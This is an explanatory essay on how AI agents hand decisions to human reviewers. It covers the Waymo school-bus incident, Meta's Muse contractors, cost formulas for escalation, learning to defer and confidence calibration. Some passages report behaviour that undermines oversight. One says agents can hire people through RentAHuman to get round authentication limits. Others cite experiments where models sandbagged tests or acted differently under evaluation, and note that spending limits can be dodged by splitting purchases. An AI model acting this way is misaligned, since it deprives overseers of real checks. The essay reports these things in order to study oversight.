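# When AI agents hand decisions to people: escalation, choice of reviewer and responsibility for errors

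## What it means for an agent to hand work to a person

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Agents shop, edit code and answer customers, and in a slightly wider sense the software that drives a robotaxi is also an agent. Many agents stop at certain points and hand a decision to a person, which is usually called escalation. The reviewer is the person who receives the case and approves, changes, rejects or answers it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use and arranges its oversight.

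### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who give driverless cars information or advice from a distance. Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, with one more vehicle behind it. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary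 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents.

The assistant was wrong, but the preliminary findings don't show that the assistant was unqualified. A qualified reviewer has the knowledge, training, information, time and authority to find and correct errors in this kind of case. A well-trained person with a poor picture lacks the necessary information through no fault of their own. The NTSB gives the assistant's location and reply, but no details of their training, the images on the screen or the time available. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies, raises the questions of whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, but answers neither. Its complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas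 assistants, who make up about half the workforce and need only a local licence. This assistant was in Michigan, so may not belong to that group.

The car's software is also under suspicion. Waymo finished updating it in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the same problem in December. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had come after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB announced its own investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A finding on the cause was therefore unlikely before early 2027.

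Even without that finding, the case pulls apart five choices that are easy to run together.

One part of handing work to a person is deciding when to ask. The car did this fairly well, since it asked while stopped. Another is deciding whom to ask, and Waymo sent the question to someone in Michigan. A third is deciding what to show that person and how to phrase the question, which here was yes-or-no. A fourth is checking the answer. This looks like the weakest point, because a single "No" was enough to release a car that had already stopped for the bus. The last is settling who is responsible for the answer once the car has acted on it. Getting any one of these right would not be enough to keep a car from driving past a bus full of children.

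### Four things an agent can ask for

"Asking a human" can mean several different things. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research up to 31 August 2026, list what agents ask people for in practice: a missing fact, permission for an irreversible step, a ruling where two policies conflict, a password, physical help, or someone to take responsibility for a judgement the agent cannot make. For most purposes, these reduce to four requests.

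The simplest handoff is a request for missing information. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the company's letter to Senator Markey, Interiano (2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks alert a specialist when they meet something like an unusual road closure, and the specialist supplies context. The truck still makes the decision. The Austin question was also a request for information, in that case about a bus, but the reply in effect gave the car permission to drive. An assistant who sees the job as labelling a picture may take less care than one who knows that a vehicle will drive based on the answer.

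When an agent asks a person for approval, it presents a plan. May Mobility, another self-driving company, explained in a letter released together with Interiano's that its remote staff suggest or approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. The reviewer needs to understand the proposed action and what could go wrong with it, which requires more than knowing what is in front of the car.

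An agent may also ask a person for expert judgement. Suppose an insurer's agent finds that two company rules give opposite results for the same claim, and asks a senior claims handler which one applies. No database holds the answer, and there may be no plan to approve. Very few people can settle this question, far fewer than can say whether a light is flashing, so this kind of request is the most likely to fail if it goes to the wrong person.

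Finally, an agent may need someone to do work that it cannot do. Meta's personal agent Muse sends emails, shops and books travel for its users, and in September 2026 Meta publicly launched a feature that lets it telephone US businesses. Some businesses refused to cooperate, and one employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up on hearing that the caller was an AI. In response, Meta let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call and saw it through. It enabled this for half of its own employees. These details come from internal posts described in The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers reached success rates of 95 to 98 per cent in some tests, and described the AI's rate only as "lower".

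The test went badly in other ways too. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported that one tester had shared information assuming that software would use it, and learned only after the call that a human had made it. Another employee found a racist reference by the contractor in the transcript of his call. The vice-president conceded that starting without proper disclosures had been "a miss" and said that Meta had rolled the feature back for now. A spokesman told Reuters that employees' response had been overwhelmingly positive. In November Meta opened Muse's calling feature to paying subscribers, according to Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*.

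People have long worked unseen behind automated services. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, cites Google's 2019 figures for Duplex, its telephone booking system. A person began about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15 per cent of those the AI began, so roughly 36 per cent of calls involved a person. Better models will reduce some of this work, but perhaps not all of it. The insurance company that hung up on Muse, for example, objected to the caller being a machine, and a more capable model would not remove that objection.

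This last request also changes who does the checking. A person judges the agent's plan when the agent asks for approval, but when the agent hands over a phone call, it has to judge whether the person did the job properly, unless the deployer arranges otherwise.

### What moves when a task moves

All of these are cases of delegation, or border on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It also requires clear roles and boundaries, clarity about what the delegator intends, and some mechanism for the parties to trust each other. On this view, dividing a job into pieces becomes delegation only when someone gains the authority to act on a piece and has to answer for how it turns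 out.

The paper distinguishes delegation from person to agent, from agent to agent, and from agent to person. Most of the literature concerns the first, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that the other two matter just as much. A single Muse call could involve two of the three, with the user delegating to Muse and Muse delegating to a contractor the user had never heard of. Machines were delegating to people before 2026. Software in ride-hailing and logistics allocates tasks to workers and sets their performance targets, and the paper cites a growing literature that links such systems to stress and health risks.

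Waymo's account implies that, under the definition, its car transferred very little to the assistant in Michigan. *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants who respond to specific requests from the driving system with advice it can use or reject, so authority over the vehicle stays with the system. Aurora and May Mobility describe their arrangements in much the same way. This is no doubt accurate about who controls the steering, but it is a poor description of what decided the outcome in Austin. The driving system relied, without checking, on a decisive fact supplied by an assistant who had no authority over the car, so blame could be shifted from either one to the other. Tomašev and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it hides who is morally and legally to blame.

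Zhu and Cai prefer the term "escalation" for when an agent turns to a person, because the agent usually asks for one piece of help and keeps the job. The term fits the school bus case well but the Muse case less well, because the Muse contractor took on the whole call. They also separate three roles that the phrase "human in the loop" blurs: the party that gives the agent its goal and authority, the operator who approves or intervenes on that party's behalf, and the people whom the action affects. The children boarding the bus were in the third group, since they bore the risk without having delegated or operated anything.

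There is no settled way for agents to hand work to people. Among the systems and specifications they examined, Zhu and Cai found no general protocol that would let an agent recruit people across institutions, pay them, prioritise their work and verify it. Their critical review does not claim to be exhaustive, so such a protocol may exist elsewhere. They did find parts of one. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data, lets a server request structured input from the user partway through a task, and the user can accept, reject or cancel the request. Agent2Agent, a standard for exchanging tasks between agents, has an "input-required" state in which a task waits for more information. Both mechanisms carry a question and return a reply, but they leave it to whoever builds the system to ensure that the person replying knows the subject.

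### The overseen system runs the oversight

When an AI agent escalates work to people, it decides which cases they review. Often the agent, or software around it, also chooses the reviewer, and it assembles most of what the reviewer sees. This limits how well the reviewer can check the agent's work, somewhat as a kitchen inspector would be limited if the kitchens decided whether and when she visited and which shelves she saw.

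Mistakes in choosing which cases to hand over do the most damage because they go unrecorded. Waymo says its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only answer requests that the driving system starts. If the system misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and the assistants' records show nothing wrong. Outsiders have even less information, since all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene. In Austin, much of the evidence came from outside the driving system and its assistants. The school district reported the violations, and the NTSB notes that the bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms.

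A marketplace called RentAHuman already has the tools an agent would need to choose its own overseer. Its interface lets an agent search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence that the work is done and release the money. Zhu and Cai discuss a preprint from February 2026 that counted 303 tasks on the site and traced 99 of them to automated channels. The posted tasks included credential fraud, impersonation and getting around authentication checks. The preprint covers one site at one time, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are elsewhere. It does show that an agent can pay a person to do what its own technical limits prevent it from doing, in which case the person does not act as a safeguard.

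A reviewer judges a case largely from what the agent sends. Zhu and Cai note that people may approve a recommendation because the agent framed it confidently, or may receive the request after the important decision has been made. These problems can arise without any intent to deceive, because an agent that misreads a case can plan badly, misjudge when to ask, and summarize the case wrongly. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation.

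All seven companies told Markey's office that their driving systems would ignore dangerous guidance, which would be a second safeguard against bad advice. Austin is a counterexample, but one case doesn't show how often the safeguard works. Staffing is a stronger argument for letting the agent select which decisions go to a person. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. People cannot watch every car at that ratio, and confirming each action by hand would remove most of the reason for having an agent. Some selection by the agent is therefore hard to avoid, and the deployer has to decide what rule it follows.

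## Setting the rule for when the agent must ask

Asking a person takes time and money, but an agent that acts alone sometimes makes an expensive mistake. A deployer can compare the expected cost of asking with that of acting alone, and have the agent ask only when asking is cheaper. Under this rule, the right moment to ask depends heavily on the person who will answer.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

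Let p be the agent error rate, the probability that the agent's proposed action in a case is wrong, and let L be the loss from a wrong action. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL.

Asking a reviewer costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time, and some errors remain afterwards. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer finds and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. An error can therefore survive a review in two ways. Either the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it, or the agent is right and the reviewer spoils the answer. Together these give q, the error rate after review:

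q = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The expected cost of a reviewed case is c + qL. The agent should ask when this is less than pL, which is to say when

(p − q)L > c

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads figures from financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because the cost of an error, the cost of a review and reviewers' performance vary by field.

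Suppose that an error costs $10,000, a review costs $40 and the agent is wrong in 3 per cent of cases. Suppose also that a qualified reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong proposals and mistakenly overrides 0.2 per cent of correct ones. In 1,000 cases, the agent makes 30 wrong proposals and 970 correct ones. The reviewer corrects 27 of the wrong proposals, misses 3 and spoils about 2 of the correct ones, which leaves about 5 errors, or 0.5 per cent. Review therefore cuts the expected loss per case by $251, from $300 to $49. This is more than the $40 that the review costs, so the agent should ask.

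An unqualified reviewer might catch 40 per cent of wrong proposals and override 1 per cent of correct ones. This person corrects 12 of the 30 errors but introduces about 10 new ones, which leaves 28, or 2.8 per cent. Review now prevents only $23 of loss per case and still costs $40, so the agent should act alone. There are 32 times as many correct proposals as wrong ones, so even a small false override rate cancels most of the benefit of catching errors.

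If the same person overrides 3.5 per cent of correct proposals, review raises the number of errors from 30 to 52, so it would not be worth having even if it were free.

| Reviewer (assumed) | Catch rate (d) | False override rate (f) | Errors left in 1,000 cases | Loss prevented per case, before the $40 cost | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 30 | – | – |
| Qualified | 90% | 0.2% | 5 | $251 | 0.7% |
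| Unqualified | 40% | 1% | 28 | $23 | 3.4% |
| Unqualified, overrides more often | 40% | 3.5% | 52 | −$220 | 9.0% |

The last column gives the agent error rate above which asking pays. To find it, write out p − q, which simplifies to p(d + f) − f. Setting this equal to c/L and solving for p gives

break-even p = (c/L + f) / (d + f)

The threshold is about 0.7 per cent for the qualified reviewer and about 3.4 per cent for the first unqualified one. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, it should therefore ask the qualified reviewer but not the unqualified one. Studying the agent alone cannot determine the right threshold, because half of the formula describes the reviewer.

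A poor reviewer can add errors however high the stakes are. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero but f stays the same, so the break-even rate never falls below f/(d + f). That floor is about 0.2 per cent for the qualified reviewer and 2.4 per cent for the unqualified one. When the agent's error rate is under 2.4 per cent, the unqualified reviewer creates more errors than they remove, and a larger L increases the loss from each error. A deployer who sends the most serious decisions to whoever is on duty may therefore be making those decisions worse.

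This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that both kinds of error cost the same. Often they don't, because a reviewer who can only block actions does less damage by blocking a good one than the agent does by carrying out a bad one. Suppose a wrongly blocked action costs $500 and nothing else changes. The unqualified reviewer now prevents $120 of loss per case and causes about $5, so asking saves money, and the break-even rate drops to about 1.1 per cent. It can therefore be worth letting someone block the agent's actions even when it isn't worth letting the same person decide in its place. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of software guards that either allow an agent's action or send it to a person, also uses unequal costs, treating a dangerous action that slips through as catastrophic and a needless question as an annoyance.

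The other assumption is that a reviewer who notices an error also corrects it. A reviewer who spots 90 per cent of wrong proposals but finds the correct answer for only two thirds of them has a catch rate of 60 per cent. In the earlier example, this reviewer would leave about 1.4 per cent of errors, compared with 0.5 per cent for the qualified reviewer.

The numbers can also change once the rule is in use. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the reviewer becomes less reliable as escalations pile up, so lowering the threshold makes reviews worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes in the cost of a review the delay it imposes on other work in the queue. A deployer who measures d and c in a low-volume trial should expect both to be worse in full operation.

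### Chow's rule and the infallible reviewer

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer goes back at least to Chow (1957), who designed a character-recognition system and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) records that the rule from this work is now called Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it in modern form. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. In the terms used above, the agent should ask once p reaches c/L.

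*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves much the same result for agents built on language models. The agent should hand over a case when its confidence falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost, and no other threshold has a lower expected cost. The proof assumes perfect calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the cost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which classified satellite and other remote-sensing images, likewise found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

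With a $40 review and a $10,000 error, the threshold in *Act or Escalate?* is 99.6 per cent confidence, so the agent asks whenever p is above 0.4 per cent. The break-even formula gives the same figure if d is 100 per cent and f is zero, so the simple rule is right for a reviewer who never makes a mistake. It is also close for the qualified reviewer, whose break-even rate is 0.7 per cent. It fails badly for the unqualified reviewer, because the agent would refer every case with an error rate between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent and lose money on each. In the cases below 2.4 per cent, the review would also add more errors than it removed.

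Chow's formula can account for a fallible reviewer if the reviewer's error rate is the same on every case, because that rate can be included in the penalty for asking. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved this formally in *Predict Responsibly*. But people are better at some cases than others, and the cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for its reviewer.

### Learning when the person does better

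Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method with the example of software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The software does poorly on melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the software's uncertain answer. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the software should hand the case over even when it is fairly confident.

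The arrangement differs slightly from review because the person answers afresh instead of correcting a proposal, but the cost rule still applies. Suppose that, in a certain kind of case, the person is wrong with probability h whether or not the agent was right. Then d is 1 − h, f is h, and the error rate after asking is h. The agent should ask when its own error rate exceeds h by more than c/L.

Madras and colleagues tested this on two real datasets, one for predicting whether defendants would reoffend and one for predicting patients' other illnesses. Real decisions were hard to get, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second classifier that had extra information. In one experiment they made it unreliable by reversing 30 per cent of its predictions for one group, either younger defendants or male patients. This made the simulated decision-maker less accurate overall than the automated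 model. Even so, the best systems that had learned to defer beat both, because they passed the decision-maker more cases from the group where it was reliable and fewer from the other. A threshold on the model's confidence could not have done this, because a confidence score doesn't show which group a case belongs to.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a better way to train such a system. Each training example consists of a case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The neural network has one output for each possible answer and one for "defer", and a standard formula turns these outputs into shares that add up to 1.

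Training then adjusts the network one example at a time. If the expert got the example wrong, the training step raises only the share of the correct answer. If the expert got it right, the step raises the share of the correct answer and the share of "defer" together, so the two compete. Written out, the quantity that training minimises is

−log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

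Let e be the probability that the expert is right in a case of this kind. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, the share of each answer settles at the probability that it is correct divided by 1 + e, and the share of "defer" settles at e/(1 + e). Every share has the same divisor, so a system that picks the largest share defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best answer. Suppose the best answer has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, that answer's share is 0.42 and the share of "defer" is 0.47, so the case goes to the expert. If the expert is right 60 per cent of the time, the shares are 0.50 and 0.38, and the system answers by itself.

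A developer could get the same comparison by training one model to answer and another to predict when the expert is right, then checking which has the higher confidence. With unlimited data and capacity, this works as well as training them together. But real models are limited, and one trained alone has to fit all the cases, including those the expert will end up answering. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases that no single straight line can classify correctly. An expert handles the larger group perfectly. A line fitted to all the cases does badly on both groups, but a system that learns to answer and defer together can leave the larger group to the expert and use a line that classifies the smaller group correctly.

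The practical gain from this varies. Mozannar and Sontag compared their joint method with the pair of separate models, a stronger baseline than a plain threshold. When the task was to sort pictures into ten classes, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, the joint method was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew five classes, the difference was almost 8 points (70.1 per cent against 62.3). The two methods were about equally accurate at sorting tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The tweet task also showed that a fair expert does not guarantee a fair system. With the separate models, adding a fair expert roughly doubled the gap between tweets in African-American English and other tweets in how often the system wrongly flagged them, compared with the classifier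 alone.

One of Mozannar and Sontag's tests used real people's judgements, sampled from crowdworkers' labels for the pictures. Fewer than a tenth of the training pictures had such labels, so they first trained a model to predict where the annotators would make mistakes and used it to fill in the rest. The average annotator alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time. With the annotator's help, the separate models were right 95.1 per cent of the time and the joint method 96.3 per cent.

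However, the joint method needed far more human work, passing 48 per cent of the pictures to a person, compared with 21 per cent for the separate models. Its extra accuracy is worth the extra questions only if a question costs less than about 4 per cent of what an error costs. At the assumed costs of $40 and $10,000, the figure is 0.4 per cent, but it might be too high in a task with less costly errors. Training included no penalty for asking, though Mozannar and Sontag note that one is easy to add.

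Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) recount that minimising the 2020 training formula, or others like it, might not find a model that works with the expert without error, even when a model of the chosen type could do so. Later formulas fix this problem.

For agents, the data are probably the bigger obstacle. The method needs a short list of possible answers, and cases with a known right answer and a record of what the expert said. A support agent that sorts complaints into eight categories could meet those conditions, but an agent that rewrites software has no such list. A system that has learned one reviewer's weaknesses may also be wrong about that reviewer's replacement. Madras and colleagues suggest that pooling data from many people could help, since people tend to share some mistakes.

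### Fixed triggers

Many deployments will lack the data for any of this. They can instead use a fixed trigger, which makes the agent ask whenever an action has a certain feature, whatever the estimated chance of error. Typically, the agent must ask if the action is irreversible, costs more than a set amount, or falls outside the agent's assigned task.

Irreversibility is the easiest of these criteria to defend, because an error that nobody can undo causes its full loss, while other errors only need correcting. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders, than on reversible ones, such as drafting emails and flagging database entries.

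The main strength of a fixed trigger is that it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. A cost rule that takes p from the agent's own software will miss its confident mistakes, just as Waymo's system of requests can. A trigger set at payments of $5,000 applies however confident the agent is. The deployer can also put the limit outside the agent, in the permissions it runs under. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website whose coding agent cannot write to the live database or publish a page, and can only propose changes. An auditor can check this kind of limit from the logs without judging anyone's probability estimates.

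But triggers send easy cases to a person along with hard ones, and they miss small, reversible mistakes. An agent may also get under a spending limit with no bad intent by splitting one purchase into three, if that is how the shop sells the goods. An "out of scope" trigger is hard to enforce because someone or something has to judge what the task includes, so it works best as a plain list of accounts and tools that the agent may use. Triggers have a particular advantage in unfamiliar situations, where past error rates are a poor guide and any estimate of p is close to a guess.

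The more serious weakness of a fixed trigger is that it ignores who answers. Suppose the trigger is a spending limit and a wrong purchase loses the whole amount. The other assumptions stay the same, including the agent's 3 per cent error rate and the $40 cost of a review. Asking the qualified reviewer then saves money on purchases above about $1,600. Asking the unqualified reviewer who overrides 1 per cent of correct proposals saves money only above about $17,400. Two companies with identical agents but different reviewers could reasonably set limits more than ten times apart.

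The two approaches can be combined. Fixed triggers, enforced through permissions, can define the actions that the agent never takes alone. Among the remaining actions, the cost rule can pick out further cases to refer, but it should not be able to cancel a trigger, because a confident agent could then bypass the limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a related division by setting, with rigid checks where conditions are stable and case-by-case escalation where they are uncertain. That seems right for the cases left to the cost rule, but it is less convincing for irreversible actions, where uncertainty is a reason to keep the fixed check and add to it.

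A trigger may also fire when nobody qualified is available. Sending the case to an unqualified person follows the procedure but may do harm. The cost rule compares only acting and asking, but an agent can often wait instead. In the example, acting alone has an expected cost of $300 per case, and asking the unqualified reviewer costs $317 including the fee. If leaving the task undone costs less than $300, the agent should wait. For the Waymo car in Austin, staying put until the bus moved off would have done very little harm.

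### Asking every time until the evidence is in

A deployer can also have the agent refer everything to a person until tests show that it may act alone. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, built such a procedure for a common design in which one model generates an answer and another verifies it. The verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, which the generator can use to try again. A release policy sets a passing score and a maximum number of attempts. If no answer passes within the limit, the task goes to a human expert.

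Before deployment, the organisation runs pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen pass mark, and an expert judges the first answer that passes. The procedure approves a policy only if a statistical test finds that so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate among released answers were at or above the organisation's limit. Because it tests many policies at once, it sets a stricter standard for each, which limits the chance of approving even one bad policy to a chosen level. It then picks the approved policy expected to release the most answers. If it approves none, every task goes to an expert.

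Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of approving a policy that breaks it. They allowed up to ten attempts and used pass marks of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. In the calibration data, retrying raised the share of correct answers from 54 per cent on the first attempt to 78 per cent on the second and 89 per cent on the tenth. Releasing every answer after ten attempts would still give an error rate of over 11 per cent.

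Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times at each budget and tested the chosen policies on 1,000 separate questions. With 1,000 expert judgements, the procedure approved nothing in 27 of the 30 runs, and on average the system answered only 2.5 per cent of the test questions itself. With 5,000 judgements, the average rose to 24.2 per cent. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2 per cent throughout. For comparison, they also tried releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row. At pass marks of 0.90 and 0.95, this released 77 to 87 per cent of answers, but 5.7 to 8.2 per cent of those were wrong. At a pass mark of 1.00, it released almost nothing.

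On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the procedure had too little evidence to approve even a policy with a low observed error rate. This policy, with a pass mark of 1.00 and up to ten attempts, had an error rate of only 1.5 per cent in the calibration data. Yet under the 5 per cent limit, the procedure approved no policy in any of 30 runs, even with 800 expert judgements, and every task went to a person. With the study's settings, the policy would need about 88 judged answers, all error-free, to pass the test. Few answers reach a score of 1.00, and the 800 judgements are spread over three pass marks. When Cho and Sun relaxed the limit to 10 per cent, the policy needed only about 43 error-free answers and was approved in 22 of the 30 runs. It then released 10.6 per cent of test questions on average, counting the runs that released none.

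The closer a policy's true error rate is to the limit, the more judgements it takes to tell them apart. In simulations, a margin of 5 percentage points required 600 judgements and a margin of 1 point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no procedure can avoid this growth. Small organisations may therefore be unable to collect enough judgements to let an agent act alone, even when the agent is good enough. The approval also lapses if the supplier changes either model, since the guarantee holds only while both stay fixed.

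The study has no data on the human side of the comparison. Its "expert evaluations" were benchmark answers, graded by software and checked against the source reports, so no working expert judged the answers under normal conditions. The method also defines a correct answer as whatever the expert judges to be correct. The guarantee covers only what the system releases, not the three quarters of tasks that still went to people at the largest budget, where an unqualified reviewer could do as much damage as before.

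Meeting an error limit does not settle whether checking answers is worth the cost. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong, within the study's limit of 5 per cent. At the assumed costs of $10,000 per error and $40 per review, that rate is above the qualified reviewer's break-even rate of 0.7 per cent but below the unqualified reviewer's 3.4 per cent. Checking these answers is therefore worth the cost for an organisation that has the qualified reviewer, but not for one that has only the unqualified reviewer.

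## Getting the agent to recognise the cases that need a person

The cost rule needs a value of p for each case before anyone knows whether the agent is right. An overall average is not enough, because an agent that is wrong in 3 per cent of cases may handle ordinary refunds almost perfectly and get half of the cross-border ones wrong. Only the cross-border refunds would then need a person. To identify such cases, developers mostly use the agent's own confidence, disagreement between repeated answers, or another model's assessment. A method called conformal prediction can then turn such a score into a rule with a known error rate.

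### Confidence and calibration

A developer can prompt the model for a confidence score, or read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Either method gives a number between 0 and 1, which may have little to do with the chance that the answer is right.

Suppose an agent reports 97 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 cases but is right in only 900. The deployer expects 30 errors and gets 100. With the unqualified reviewer from the earlier example, the agent should ask once p passes 3.4 per cent. Its reported error rate of 3 per cent is just under that, so it acts alone every time, at an expected loss of $1,000 per case. Asking would have reduced the expected loss to $730, including the $40 fee. The agent therefore sends too few cases to the reviewer, which adds $270 to the expected loss on each one it keeps.

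With the qualified reviewer, the threshold is 0.7 per cent. The same agent still asks for review, because its reported error rate of 3 per cent and its true rate of 10 per cent are both above the threshold. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the reported and true error rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The usual way to correct an agent's confidence scores is to compare its past scores with its past results. If it was right in only 90 per cent of the cases where it reported 97 per cent confidence, a reported 97 is then treated as 90. This corrects the level of the scores but cannot make them better at separating the cases the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 97 per cent on every case, and is right 97 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which cases to send to a person.

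An experiment on public-sector classification shows how fragile a threshold can be. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight versions of the set-up, for instance with and without worked examples. They were about equally accurate, matching human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of questions. Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight, flagging any answer whose score, taken from the model's word probabilities, was below 0.99.

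With the standard instructions, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of answers. The rest matched the coders 83.6 per cent of the time, which implies a match rate of only about 45 per cent for the flagged answers, so the score did identify harder cases. With instructions to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of answers, or about 11 questions out of 1,200. The answers it did not flag matched the coders 68.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 68.5 per cent for the full set. Across the eight versions, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

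This may be partly due to how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons before answering, the procedure may take the probability from a point before the final label, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a deployer could easily make the same mistake, and the accuracy figures would not reveal it. The experiment also didn't test what reviewers would do with the flagged cases. A deployer who changes the prompt or the model should measure the threshold again, and should treat a sudden drop in escalations as a possible fault.

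### Repeated answers and second models

A developer can run the same case several times and call a person if the answers differ, instead of relying on a score. Yorke ran the standard version five times without changing anything, and 65 of the 1,200 questions received more than one label. About 365 labels differed from the human coders', so even if all 65 unstable questions were among those, repetition would have caught fewer than one in five. Yorke used the setting that makes the model's output least random, so a higher setting would probably expose more disagreement between runs.

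Varying the instructions worked better. The eight versions disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions that had a full set of labels. On those, the standard version matched the coders about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent where all eight agreed. Sending every disputed question to a person would have caught a little under half of the mismatches, but it would have required eight runs per question and human review of almost a quarter of the questions.

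It would have missed the other 191, where all eight versions gave the same label and the coders gave a different one. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, since many questions touch on more than one topic, but the eight labels all came from runs of one model, so they are not independent.

Repetition has a further limit when an agent takes actions, because it tests only the plan. The agent can draft a payment five times and compare the drafts, but it cannot send the payment five times, so the deployer learns nothing about surprises that come up while the agent carries out the plan.

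A second model can also act as a verifier, as in Cho and Sun's procedure. It has a catch rate and a false override rate, so the deployer can assess it with the same formula as a human reviewer, using a much smaller c. The main danger is that it misses the same problems as the agent, which is likely if both run on the same model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, guarded against this when they generated test tasks by machine. They had a model from a different family search for flaws in each task, and software replayed the steps to confirm that they ran. Three people then checked a sample of 100 tasks and judged 94 to 98 of them well designed. This is a good result for the two checks combined, but it doesn't show how much the second model contributed.

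### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction gives the agent a set of possible actions that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses in advance. The agent acts if the set holds one action and asks a person if it holds more.

For example, a developer might want the set of actions to include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, and have 99 past cases in which someone has marked the right action. The developer records the probability that the model gave to the right action in each case and uses the tenth lowest of these 99 numbers as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.25, the set for a new case contains every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, the probability that the model gives to its right action is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the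 99 sorted numbers. Only 10 of those positions are below the cut-off, so the set includes the right action at least 90 per cent of the time.

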